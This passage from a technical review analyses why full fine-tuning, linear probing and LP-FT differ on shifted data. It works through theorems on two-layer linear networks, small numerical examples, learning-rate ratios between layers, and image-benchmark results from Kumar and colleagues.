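where $R_\star$ is the set of directions that the ideal features respond to and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. They suggest 10,000 inputs, 100 features and a training span of 5,000 dimensions as typical sizes. With 25,000 examples, a 10% chance of failure and the angles one would expect for a random training span, the permitted distance is around 0.00002, times an unknown constant. Distances run from 0 to 2. Probing may well win with much worse features than that, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

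On the training distribution, the order reverses and fine-tuning has lower error than probing. Proposition 3.6 assumes that the pretrained features are imperfect, that the training subspace is not specially positioned to hide this, and that fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. In a two-layer linear network, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global one, so fine-tuning fits all the examples. Because the labels have no noise and the examples span the whole subspace, it also predicts every new input from the training distribution correctly. Probing can adjust only $k$ numbers, which is too few to fit a training subspace with more than $k$ dimensions.

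For instance, suppose the pretrained feature is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the true weights are $(1, 1)$ and the data vary equally along both axes. The best head is 1.4, so linear probing predicts 0.84 on axis 1 and 1.12 on axis 2. Full fine-tuning predicts the correct value, 1, on both axes.

This advantage requires enough data. With fewer than $m$ examples, some directions of the training distribution itself lie outside the span of the training examples, so the mechanism that hurts predictions on shifted data can also hurt in-distribution ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may explain Kornblith and colleagues' finding that probing can outperform fine-tuning with very few images. Unlike the explanation based on variance, this one would apply even if every label were correct.

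### How much depends on good features

We can use the two-input case to check what happens when pretraining gets the direction slightly wrong. The true weights are still $(1, 1)$, so the correct prediction on axis 2 is 1. The data still lie on axis 1, and the head starts at zero.

| Pretrained feature | Linear probing on axis 2 | Full fine-tuning on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.75 (error 0.25) | 0.51 (error 0.49) |
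| $(0.707, 0.707)$ | 1.00 (error 0) | 0.625 (error 0.375) |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 1.33 (error 0.33) | 0.73 (error 0.27) |

A pretrained feature of $(0.6, 0.8)$ responds too strongly on axis 2. Probing scales the whole feature up to fit axis 1, so it overshoots on axis 2. Fine-tuning also strengthens the response on axis 1, so it needs a smaller head, which partly cancels the pretrained error. With $(0.8, 0.6)$, the pretrained feature is too weak on axis 2 and fine-tuning weakens its influence there further, so the errors add.

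That is why $\epsilon$ enters the lower bound with a minus sign. Worse features don't always mean a larger error, because the two mistakes can offset each other. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is very unlikely and hope later work will rule it out, but with one feature it isn't rare. Fine-tuning does better on axis 2 whenever the pretrained direction leans more than about 7 degrees from the true one towards axis 2, which covers 38 of the 90 degrees between the axes. Kumar and colleagues also say that probing wins in the two-dimensional picture unless the feature is exactly parallel or perpendicular to the data. This holds for nearly perfect features, but the last row shows a case where it fails. With many features, cancellation would have to happen in many directions at once, so it may well be less common.

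There are also good reasons to expect imperfect features. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, studied deep linear networks pretrained from very small initial weights on one linear task. The features collapse until they respond only to the single direction which that task needs. If the new task's true weights have length 1 and make an angle $\theta$ with that direction, the expected error of linear probing on $n$ examples is

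$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n - 2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for freezing weights, with one weight left free and $\sin^2\theta$ as the cost of the frozen part. At 30 degrees a quarter of the target's variance is out of reach, however many examples there are. Pretraining on one narrow task is thus a poor way to satisfy the premise. Kumar and colleagues have in mind pretraining on broad data that includes inputs like both the familiar and the shifted ones.

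### The initial head and the test directions

The alignment of the head matters as much as the quality of the features. With perfect features, starting the head at 1 instead of 0 reduces the error on axis 2 after fine-tuning from 0.375 to 0.20, because the final prediction is 0.80. Starting it at 1.414 gives no error, because the network already fits the example.

If the head starts at $-1.414$, the invariant keeps it from crossing zero. Fine-tuning then fits the example by reversing the sign of the feature on axis 1, and the network predicts $-1$ on axis 2. Because $\varphi$ compares squares, it does not depend on the head's sign and is zero here. The lower bound is therefore uninformative even though the true error is 2, so a small $\varphi$ does not guarantee a small error.

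Choosing a different scale for a random head does not solve the problem, because the head will still seldom have the right component along $v_\star$. Kumar and colleagues show that for a Gaussian $v_0$ of any variance, $\varphi^2$ is at least a constant times $\delta\,(v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2$ with probability $1 - \delta$.

The remaining assumption is that some test inputs lie outside the span of the training inputs. If they all lie within it, a fine-tuned network that fits its training examples is also correct on every test input, even if its features are distorted. In this model, a shift that only changes how often directions within that span occur therefore does no harm.

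The meaning of "outside the span" is less clear for real images, because a dataset of 50,000 photographs with 3,072 values each can span every direction in pixel space. Kumar and colleagues point out, but leave to future work, that one can also approximate a deep network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its output with respect to its weights. Each gradient has one entry per weight, and the network has far more weights than there are examples, so most directions are outside the span.

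*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) analyzes feature changes using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing their gradients with respect to the network's parameters. In this approximation, the change in an input's features is a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes its current error multiplied by the head and by its similarity to the input. In the linear model, the similarity is just $x \cdot x_i$, which is zero for every training example when $x$ is orthogonal to their span, so the features of such inputs never change. In a deep network, few inputs have exactly zero similarity to the training data, but the less an input resembles the training examples, the less its features change. The approximation holds the gradients fixed, so it is most reliable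 for short fine-tuning runs.

### Starting from a probed head

If a badly aligned head causes the damage, one remedy is to align the head before changing the features. LP-FT does this by first training a linear head on the frozen features, then fine-tuning the whole network starting from that head. The method predates the theory, but Kumar and colleagues gave a reason to expect it to help on shifted data, and it had the best average accuracy in their image experiments.

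The theoretical case for LP-FT is Proposition 3.7. If the pretrained features are perfect up to a rotation and the angle conditions hold, full fine-tuning from a random Gaussian head has positive error on shifted data at all times, while LP-FT has zero error at all times. LP-FT achieves this because, with perfect features, the probing loss has a unique minimum at the ideal head. There the network fits every example, so $g = 0$, both gradients vanish, and the fine-tuning stage changes nothing.

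So in the one case where the proposition applies, linear probing alone would do equally well. Kumar and colleagues call the proposition a "first cut result". LP-FT is interesting in practice because the features are imperfect and fine-tuning can improve them, but there is much less theory for that case.

In a three-input example, let the true weights be $(1, 1, 1)$ and the pretrained feature be $(0.707, 0.707, 0)$, which has no weight on the third input. The fine-tuning data vary equally along axes 1 and 3, and axis 2 is again the unseen direction. The correct output for a unit input along any axis is 1. We can find the end points from the invariant, as before.

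| Method | Axis 1 (trained) | Axis 3 (trained) | Axis 2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starting at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| LP-FT | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |

LP-FT learns the missing input, which probing alone cannot do, and disturbs the unseen direction about a third as much as full fine-tuning does. Some disturbance remains because the probed head can't fit the data by itself and has to adjust again once the feature starts to change.

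LP-FT doesn't always beat full fine-tuning, even in such small cases. With the feature $(0.6, 0.8)$ and data on axis 1 only, the probe fits its example exactly, so the second stage changes nothing. LP-FT therefore has the same error as the probe, 0.33, which is worse than the 0.27 of full fine-tuning.

For imperfect features in general, nobody has proved an upper bound on the error of LP-FT in this setting. The invariant rules out some weights that fine-tuning might otherwise reach, which gives a lower bound when the initial head is wrong. An upper bound requires knowing which weights fine-tuning does reach, and Kumar and colleagues note that the equations have no closed-form solution except in very special cases. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) has since extended those cases, with exact dynamics for two-layer linear networks that start "$\lambda$-balanced", meaning the invariant is a multiple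 of the identity matrix. A zero head on features with perpendicular rows of length 1 satisfies this condition. LP-FT does not satisfy it when there are two or more features, because $vv^\top$ for the probed head has only one nonzero direction.

### Other reasons LP-FT might work, and a case where it does not

Tomihari and Sato's approximation gives two reasons why the features change less after probing. The first, which is close to Kumar and colleagues' explanation, is that the errors on the training examples are smaller. The second is that the head is larger. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, so the head continues to grow during probing. The change in the features scales with the head's size, but the resulting change in the outputs scales with its square. With a larger head, a smaller change in the features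 can therefore produce the same change in the outputs. In experiments on language tasks, Tomihari and Sato found that the head grew considerably more during probing than during full fine-tuning or LoRA. The squared loss in the linear model doesn't have this effect, because it reaches its minimum once the predictions match the targets. The larger head can also make the predicted probabilities less accurate, though rescaling the outputs afterwards corrects this.

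Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a setting in which LP-FT delays feature distortion but doesn't prevent it. The target is a sum of several ReLU features. Pretraining has learned all but one exactly, and a spare neuron with small random weights can learn the missing one. Even with unlimited data, a linear probe gives the known features the wrong head weights because it uses those features to compensate for the missing one. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, the head weights have to change back, and the known features change with them.

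Boursier and Flammarion tested this with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. LP-FT did well for the first epochs, but then its test loss rose. To measure distortion, they refitted the head to the pretraining task and computed the remaining error. By that measure, LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. All the methods except linear probing reached almost zero training loss, so the differences among them came from which solution each one found.

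Training the head much faster than the features worked better in these experiments. The network learned the missing feature with almost no distortion, although it took more epochs. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the network can recover the new feature from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, regardless of how many features it had already learned. The proof applies in the limit where the head adapts instantly and the spare neuron starts out vanishingly small, and it assumes perpendicular features and many more inputs than features.

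The two-input linear case shows the same tendency. If the head learns $c$ times as fast as the feature, the conserved quantity becomes $v^2 - c\,(b_1^2 + b_2^2)$. With perfect features and a head that starts at zero, the prediction on axis 2 is 0.625 for $c = 1$, 0.87 for $c = 10$, and 0.98 for $c = 100$.

But a fast head can also increase the error. In the three-input example there is no spare neuron, so the one feature has to learn the missing input itself. An infinitely fast head then keeps $b_1^2 + b_3^2$ fixed at 0.5, so each of the two trained weights ends at 0.5 and the head rises to 2. The prediction on the unseen axis becomes 1.41, and its error is larger than with LP-FT or with full fine-tuning at equal rates.

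## The proof that tuning only the first layer can beat full fine-tuning

The lower bound for full fine-tuning is informative only when the head starts out badly aligned, but a network can often keep its existing head. For example, a classifier trained on clean photographs needs no new head for photographs obscured by frost, because the classes are the same. Lee and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning can do harm on shifted data even if the head starts perfect, and that freezing the head and training only the first layer can avoid this harm. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning may do no harm in this case.

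Their Theorem 1 is an existence result. For any $\delta > 0$, there are a source distribution, a target distribution, a network size and a number of examples for which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$L_{\text{target}}(\text{full fine-tuning at time } t) \;>\; L_{\text{target}}(\text{first-layer tuning at convergence}) \;=\; 0 \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Here $L_{\text{target}}$ is the average squared error on new target data. First-layer tuning ends with zero error, while full fine-tuning has some error throughout training. The theorem doesn't give the size of that error or show how common such cases are.

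### The source and target data

The network is again $v \cdot Bx$, trained by gradient flow. The correct output is $w_\star \cdot x$ for both source and target data, so only the inputs differ between them.

Source inputs span a subspace with $d_{\text{src}}$ dimensions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half come from $d_{\text{orth}}$ new directions perpendicular to that subspace. Pretraining starts from random Gaussian weights and continues until the error on source data is zero. Since source inputs have no component in the new directions, pretraining leaves the first layer's weights in those directions at their random starting values.

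The number of fine-tuning examples $n$ must lie between two limits:

$$10\, d_{\text{orth}} \log\frac{2}{\delta} \;<\; n \;<\; d_{\text{src}}.$$

If the number of examples is between the two limits, the examples leave at least one source direction uncovered and very probably cover all the new ones. With five new directions and a 5% chance of failure, the lower limit is about 184, so 185 examples and 200 source directions would satisfy both limits. The factor of 10 in the lower limit is larger than necessary, since about 92 of the 185 examples would come from the new directions, and five are enough to cover them. Even 20 examples would include at least five from the new directions with probability 99.4%.

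The pretrained network therefore already handled half of the target data perfectly. Any error that fine-tuning introduces on that half counts as both forgetting and overfitting, which researchers have to measure separately in most of the experiments.

### Why first-layer tuning makes no errors

Lemma 1 covers first-layer tuning, and its proof goes through the target inputs by direction.

1. With the head frozen, the prediction is linear in $B$, so the squared loss is convex and gradient flow reaches the lowest possible training loss. That minimum is zero, because a suitable $B$ can turn any nonzero head into any linear function.
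2. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of coin flips strays from its average, shows that at least $d_{\text{orth}}$ examples probably come from the new directions. Those examples almost surely span all of them. A linear function that is right on a spanning set is right on every combination, so the network is correct throughout the new directions.
3. The same reasoning applies to source inputs that are combinations of the source examples.
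4. The remaining source directions are perpendicular to every training input. Their features do not change, and neither does the head, so the predictions keep their pretrained values, which were correct.

The result also has a shorter proof. With $v$ fixed, the overall weights $w = B^\top v$ follow $dw/dt = -2\|v\|^2 g$, where $g$ is again the error-weighted sum of the training inputs. This is ordinary linear regression at a different speed, so the error is the one-layer expression from Shachaf and colleagues, $\|\Sigma^{1/2}P_\perp(w_\star - w_0)\|^2$. On the target data, $w_\star$ and $w_0$ differ only in the new directions, and the examples cover all of those, so their projected difference, and therefore the error, is zero. The argument works for any number of features.

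Because of pretraining, first-layer tuning needs examples that cover only the new directions, whereas a network trained from scratch would need examples spanning all $d_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{orth}}$ directions.

### Why full fine-tuning always makes some

Lemma 2 assumes a single feature, so the head is one number $v$ and the first layer is a vector $b$. The proof supposes that full fine-tuning has reached zero target error at some moment and derives a contradiction. It uses two facts established earlier: features don't change for inputs perpendicular to the training data, and $v^2 - \|b\|^2$ stays constant.

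The error can be zero only if the head equals its pretrained value. There are fewer examples than source directions, so some source input $x_s$ is perpendicular to every example. Fine-tuning doesn't change its feature $b \cdot x_s$, and the pretrained model's prediction for $x_s$ was correct and nonzero. With any other head, the prediction $v\,(b \cdot x_s)$ would be wrong, and so would predictions for source inputs close to $x_s$.

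But a network with the pretrained head cannot have zero error either. If $v$ has its old value, then by the invariant $b$ has its old length. The part of $b$ in the source directions must also be unchanged, because the same head has to produce the same correct answers from it. So the part in the new directions must also have its old length, which is left over from the random initialization. Correct answers in the new directions require that length to be exactly $\|w_{\star,\text{new}}\|/|v|$, where $w_{\star,\text{new}}$ is the part of the true weights in those directions, and the probability of a match is zero.

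The first layer has to grow to handle the new inputs, and the invariant makes the head grow with it. For some source inputs, there is no example that could correct for the larger head.

Lee and colleagues assume that $w_\star$ gives a nonzero answer for every nonzero source input. This can't hold in two or more dimensions, where every linear function is zero somewhere besides the origin. But the proof needs only one uncovered source direction with a nonzero answer, and one almost surely exists as long as $w_\star$ isn't zero on the entire source subspace.

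### A three-input example

Suppose pretraining has left the head at $v = 1$ and the feature weights at $b = (1, 1, 0)$, so the network computes $x_1 + x_2$. Axes 1 and 2 are the source directions, and axis 3 is new. The true weights are $(1, 1, 2)$. The two fine-tuning examples are the input $(1, 0, 0)$ with answer 1 and the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with answer 2. Neither example covers axis 2, where the network is already right.

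First-layer tuning does not change $b_1$, because the first example already fits, but it raises $b_3$ from 0 to 2. The network then computes $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$, which is correct for every input.

Full fine-tuning also leaves $b_2$ at 1. That makes $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_3^2$ constant, and it starts at 0. Training stops when $v\,b_1 = 1$ and $v\,b_3 = 2$, so

$$v^2 = \frac{1}{v^2} + \frac{4}{v^2}, \qquad v^4 = 5, \qquad v = 1.495.$$

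The head has grown by about half, to $1.495$. On axis 1 the feature shrank to $0.669$, which offsets that growth. On axis 2 the feature stayed at $1$, so the prediction there is $1.495 \times 1 = 1.495$.

| Method | Axis 1 | Axis 2 (no example) | Axis 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First-layer tuning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 1.495 | 2 |
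| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Linear probing doesn't help because the feature is zero on axis 3, so no head can produce a nonzero answer there. The best it can do is keep the pretrained head, $v = 1$. LP-FT therefore starts its second stage from the pretrained network and reaches the same solution as full fine-tuning, with the same error on axis 2. Probing first makes no difference here because it protects against a bad head, and the pretrained head was already right.

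Stopping early doesn't fix the prediction either. When the output on axis 3 reaches 1.0, halfway to its target, the output on axis 2 has already risen to about 1.25. Even axis 1, which started out correct and has its own example, is temporarily off by 0.19.

A third example, on axis 2 with answer 1, closes the gap. The head still grows, to 1.414, but now the feature weights can adjust everywhere, ending at $(0.707, 0.707, 1.414)$, and all three predictions are right. Likewise, in the general construction full fine-tuning has no persistent disadvantage once the examples span the source directions as well. (With two examples and two source directions, the three-input case doesn't meet the condition $n < d_{\text{src}}$. It has the same outcome because only one of the two examples is a source input, so axis 2 remains uncovered.)

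### The size of the gap

The error that remains after full fine-tuning is positive, but it can be small. Suppose half of the test inputs lie along axis 3 and a quarter along each of the other two axes, all with length 1. The pretrained network then has an average squared error of 2. Full fine-tuning reduces this by 97%, to 0.061, while first-layer tuning reduces it to zero.

The head drifts further when there is more to learn. If the true weight on axis 3 is $a$ instead of 2, the head ends at $(1 + a^2)^{1/4}$. The prediction on axis 2 is then 1.06 for $a = 0.5$, 1.19 for $a = 1$ and 2.03 for $a = 4$. For small $a$ the error is about $a^2/4$, so a small addition to the task does little damage.

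The same calculation works for any number of inputs, as long as there is one feature. Suppose pretraining started from very small weights, which leaves the head and the feature vector with equal lengths. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the source weights' squared length that lies in uncovered directions, and $\tau$ the squared length of the new weights divided by that of the source weights. Full fine-tuning multiplies the prediction for every uncovered source input by the same factor $r$, where

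$$r^2 = \frac{\alpha + \sqrt{(2 - \alpha)^2 + 4\tau}}{2}.$$

With 200 source directions and 185 examples, 93 of them source inputs, about 53.5% of the source weights' squared length typically lies in uncovered directions. If the new weights are as long as the source weights ($\tau = 1$), predictions in those directions are 23% too large, and the squared error averaged over all source inputs is 2.8% of the variance of the correct answers. If the new weights are only a tenth as long, predictions in those directions are 0.3% too large, which is negligible.

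So the theorem's mechanism can cause errors ranging from negligible to large. A small target dataset leads to a large error only if the task also requires a substantial change to the features.

### Slowing the head down

Freezing the head is the limiting case of giving it a lower learning rate. If the head learns $c$ times as fast as the first layer, $v^2 - c\,\|b\|^2$ is constant. In the three-input example, the final head then satisfies

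$$v^4 - (1 - c)\,v^2 - 5c = 0.$$

| Head's learning rate relative to the first layer's | Prediction on axis 2 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 (first-layer tuning) | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1.019 |
| 1/10 | 1.135 |
| 1 (full fine-tuning) | 1.495 |
| 2.6 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 1.97 |

Making the head learn 10 times more slowly reduces the error on axis 2 from 49.5% to 13.5%, and making it learn 100 times more slowly reduces the error to 1.9%. Every weight is still trainable, and the network still fits both examples exactly. All rows but the first have the same number of free parameters, so that number can't explain the differences among them.

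Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved this one-feature network exactly, with separate learning rates for the two layers. They show that when the conserved quantity is large and positive, as it is when the head has a very low learning rate, the overall weights change as they would in ordinary linear regression. The two-layer network then behaves like the one-layer model, in which fine-tuning doesn't change the weights in uncovered directions.

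Changing the scale of the layers can have the same effect as changing their learning rates, because the conserved quantity depends on both. Doubling the head and halving all the feature weights leaves the pretrained network's predictions unchanged, but it cuts the error on axis 2 after full fine-tuning from 49.5% to 9.5%, exactly as a head learning rate 16 times lower would. Two pretrained networks that make the same predictions on every input can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) also finds that the relative scale of the layers matters in a different kind of linear network.

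The usual practice is to give the head a higher learning rate than the layers below it. *Learning Rate Engineering* (2026) describes ULMFiT, Howard and Ruder's 2018 method for fine-tuning language models, which divides the learning rate by 2.6 at each layer from the top down. The reasoning is that lower layers hold general features that need smaller updates. In the three-input example, using that ratio raises the error from 49.5% to 70%.

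The layer that pretraining got right should move slowly, so whether the head should learn faster or slower than the features depends on the case. In the earlier two-input case, the features were perfect and the head started at zero, and a fast head reduced the error. Here the head is right and the features lack something, so a slow head works better. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) studies a related question in linear networks with two and three layers, using the exact test loss after two training steps to work out when unequal rates are better than equal ones.

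### When new inputs overlap with old ones

The proof requires the new directions to be perpendicular to the source directions. Otherwise, a source input perpendicular to the source examples might not be perpendicular to the new examples, and step 4 of the argument for first-layer tuning fails.

First-layer tuning loses most of its advantage if the example on axis 3 is replaced with the input $(0, 1, 1)$, whose correct answer is 3. The pretrained network outputs 1, and the missing 2 belongs entirely to axis 3, but that can't be determined from the example. First-layer tuning splits the correction equally between axes 2 and 3 and ends with overall weights of $(1, 2, 1)$. Its prediction on axis 2, which was perfect before fine-tuning, is now wrong by 1.0. Full fine-tuning also splits the correction and enlarges the head to 1.45, and its error on axis 2 is 1.23.

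The order can also reverse. Suppose the example is instead $(0, 1, -2)$, with correct answer $-3$.

| Method | Axis 2 (correct: 1) | Axis 3 (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer tuning | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.70 |

Full fine-tuning is now closer on both axes. The input $(0, 2, 1)$, which is perpendicular to both examples, shows why. Its correct answer is 4, and the pretrained network outputs 2. First-layer tuning leaves that output at 2, while full fine-tuning raises it to 2.51 because its head grows. Leaving the output unchanged in a direction the examples don't cover helps only if the pretrained network was already right there, and with overlapping inputs it may not be.

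### A changed rule, imperfect pretraining and noise

A similar reversal happens when the correct rule changes. Suppose every target input is a source input at half brightness, with the same answer as before. The correct weights are then twice the pretrained ones in every direction. The three-weight network from the beginning is an example if the correct output on its second axis is 2. Linear probing then gets that output exactly right, and first-layer tuning does worse than full fine-tuning. Shachaf and colleagues find that in deeper linear networks, fine-tuning all the layers tends to cancel differences in scale between the source and target tasks.

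Theorem 1 fits corrupted photographs poorly, though it is commonly read as explaining why first-layer tuning works well on them. Corruption alters every image, whereas the theorem's target data include unaltered source inputs and the rule stays the same. Lee and colleagues analyse corruption in a separate proposition, which shows that a suitable first layer exists if the corruption is reversible. It does not show that a few examples are enough to find that layer, or that full fine-tuning would do worse.

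Imperfect pretraining weakens the result more gradually. In the three-input example, suppose pretraining had left the second feature weight at $p$ instead of 1. First-layer tuning keeps the prediction on axis 2 at $p$, while full fine-tuning changes it to $1.495\,p$. Full fine-tuning is more accurate on axis 2 whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 0.80, and it is almost exactly right at $p = 0.67$. If $p$ is above 1, full fine-tuning increases the error.

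Label noise keeps first-layer tuning from getting a perfect score even when every other premise holds. First-layer tuning is linear regression, so the earlier formulas for noise apply. In the case with 200 source directions and 185 examples, if inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction and label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, fitting 93 source examples exactly adds an error of $(93/106)\,\sigma^2 \approx 0.88\,\sigma^2$ on source inputs. The noise adds only $0.06\,\sigma^2$ on the five new directions, where there are far more examples than directions.

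Noise with 4% of the variance of the answers would therefore give first-layer tuning an error of about 3.5% on source inputs, more than the 2.8% that the changed head caused in full fine-tuning without noise. Full fine-tuning would not necessarily have a lower error on the same noisy data, because it fits the noise too. But when data is noisy, the effect in the theorem may not be the largest source of error, and stopping before the examples fit exactly could matter more than which layer is frozen.

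### Wider and nonlinear networks

The argument extends to a linear network with $k$ features if the uncovered source inputs produce $k$ linearly independent feature vectors, which requires at least $k$ uncovered directions. Zero error then forces the whole head back to its pretrained value $v_0$, just as it did when the head was a single number. Multiplying the invariant $vv^\top - BB^\top$ by $v_0^\top$ on the left and $v_0$ on the right shows that the overall weights $B^\top v_0$ must have the same length as before fine-tuning. Their source part is unchanged, so their new part must already have had the right length, which again has probability zero. Full fine-tuning therefore has a positive error in these wider networks too, although the argument doesn't show how large it is.

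The proof of Lemma 1 no longer works for networks with a ReLU between the layers. Each neuron's weights still change only by combinations of training inputs, so an input perpendicular to every training input keeps its features. But some inputs have one component that the training examples cover and another that they don't. In a linear network, the prediction for such an input is the sum of the predictions for its two components. A ReLU acts on both components at once, so a change made to fit the covered one can alter the result for the combination. First-layer tuning could then introduce errors on source inputs even with a perfect frozen head.

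The slow-head remedy may not carry over to ReLU networks either. Kunin and colleagues find that when these networks are trained from small initial weights, making the earlier layer learn faster can speed up feature learning. The set of neurons that respond to each input changes quickly, even though the weights move little. But in a linear network, the same imbalance makes training resemble linear regression. Their experiments train networks from scratch, so it is uncertain how far this applies to a pretrained network with large, useful features.

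The closest later result for ReLU networks is Boursier and Flammarion's. As in Lee and colleagues' theorem, the target task adds something new to what pretraining learned, and the benefit of pretraining takes the same form. Learning $m$ old features and one new one from scratch would need at least on the order of $md$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, while fine-tuning needs only on the order of $d$.

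Their remedy is a very fast head, the opposite of a frozen one, but the two results are compatible. The fast head works by making the spare neuron in their network change much faster than the others, and the three-input example has no spare neuron.

Boursier and Flammarion also point out that one could freeze the known neurons, including their head weights, and train only the spare one, which would reduce the task to learning a single ReLU neuron. This more closely resembles Theorem 1, since it freezes everything that pretraining got right, but it requires knowing which neurons those are. In their experiments, a penalty on how far the first-layer weights move from their pretrained values did well without that knowledge, but it did much worse when they applied it to the head as well.

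## Fine-tuning and linear probing compared on shifted image data

In the linear model, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on shifted data when the pretrained features are good, the new head starts badly aligned, and some shifted inputs lie outside the training span. To test whether deep image classifiers behave the same way, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT on ten distribution shifts. Most later work on LP-FT builds on these 2022 results.

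### Results on ten shifts

The ten shifts use six training sets. Living-17 and the larger Entity-30 test a network on unfamiliar varieties of its training categories. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches and the shifted ones are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. FMoW has satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing. CIFAR-10 has two shifted test sets: STL, a separate collection with mostly the same classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a close replication of CIFAR-10. ImageNet has four: the close replication ImageNetV2, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), and photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong (ImageNet-A).

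The ImageNet experiments started from a CLIP vision transformer. The other experiments started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, pretrained with CLIP for DomainNet, on satellite images for FMoW, and with MoCo-v2 for the rest. MoCo-v2 learns features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs.

For both full fine-tuning and LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates (three on ImageNet) and chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the highest accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. They tuned the linear probes on the same kind of data and used the shifted images only for the final test.

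| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy (%) | Average out-of-distribution accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The gap between the first two methods varies a lot from one shift to another.

| Shifted test set | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | Probing's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
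| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 2.7 |
| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |

Fine-tuning outperformed linear probing only on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicate the training data. Features adapted to the training distribution still help on such similar images.

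DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of linear probing's average lead over fine-tuning. Over the other seven shifts, probing leads by an average of only 1.2 points. All three large gaps come from CLIP models, whose pretraining images include photographs and sketches, so their frozen features probably already represented the shifted images well.

A shortage of training images doesn't explain the gap. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, and two of the three largest gaps came from ImageNet, the largest set. Probing was more accurate in-distribution only on DomainNet (89.4% to 84.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be due to DomainNet's small training set of about 20,000 images, but FMoW's is about as small, and fine-tuning was 7.4 points more accurate in-distribution on that dataset.

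Full fine-tuning can also be unstable on smaller training sets. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports this instability in the two smaller vision transformers it tuned on 5,123 images to detect image manipulation. Their average F1 scores were only 0.221 and 0.110, where 1 is perfect. The largest model reached 0.681, although it had the most weights to overfit with.

### How much LP-FT adds

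LP-FT had the best in-distribution accuracy on every training set except FMoW, where it fell between the other two methods. Kumar and colleagues count it as equal or better on all ten shifts. (On Entity-30 probing was 0.9 points ahead, which is within the uncertainty between runs.)

About 60% of LP-FT's average lead over probing comes from the two CIFAR-10 shifts, STL and CIFAR-10.1, where LP-FT reached 90.7% and 93.5%. Probing was 5.5 points behind fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 itself, which suggests that the features needed adapting. On Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, LP-FT beat probing by a point or less. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with two CLIP models, probing beat LP-FT on the shifted images, by 78.6% to 77.0% and by 87.6% to 86.1%. LP-FT still beat full fine-tuning by 9.7 and 4.6 points.

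LP-FT can be more accurate than full fine-tuning on shifted data even when the two are equally accurate in-distribution. Kumar and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks at points in training when both had 97.2% in-distribution accuracy. On STL, the LP-FT network reached 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%.

### Testing the feature-distortion explanation

If distortion causes the gap, fine-tuning should move the features of images like the training data further than those of shifted images. Kumar and colleagues measured this on five datasets, for both full fine-tuning and LP-FT, and found this pattern in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW, where the features of shifted images moved about 15% further.

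LP-FT should also move features less, since its head needs less correction. On Living-17, features moved an average of 0.0011 for in-distribution images and 0.0009 for shifted ones, nearly 20 times less than under full fine-tuning. The reduction was about 9-fold on FMoW, 100-fold on Entity-30 and 1,000-fold on DomainNet. But the amount of movement predicts accuracy poorly. On shifted images, LP-FT was 4.8 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on FMoW but only 1.6 points more accurate on Entity-30.

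In the linear model, full fine-tuning never does well on shifted data, even if it is stopped early. To test this more directly, Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, and the regularization for probing. Accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for probing, so the gap shrank only from 6.9 to 5.8 points.

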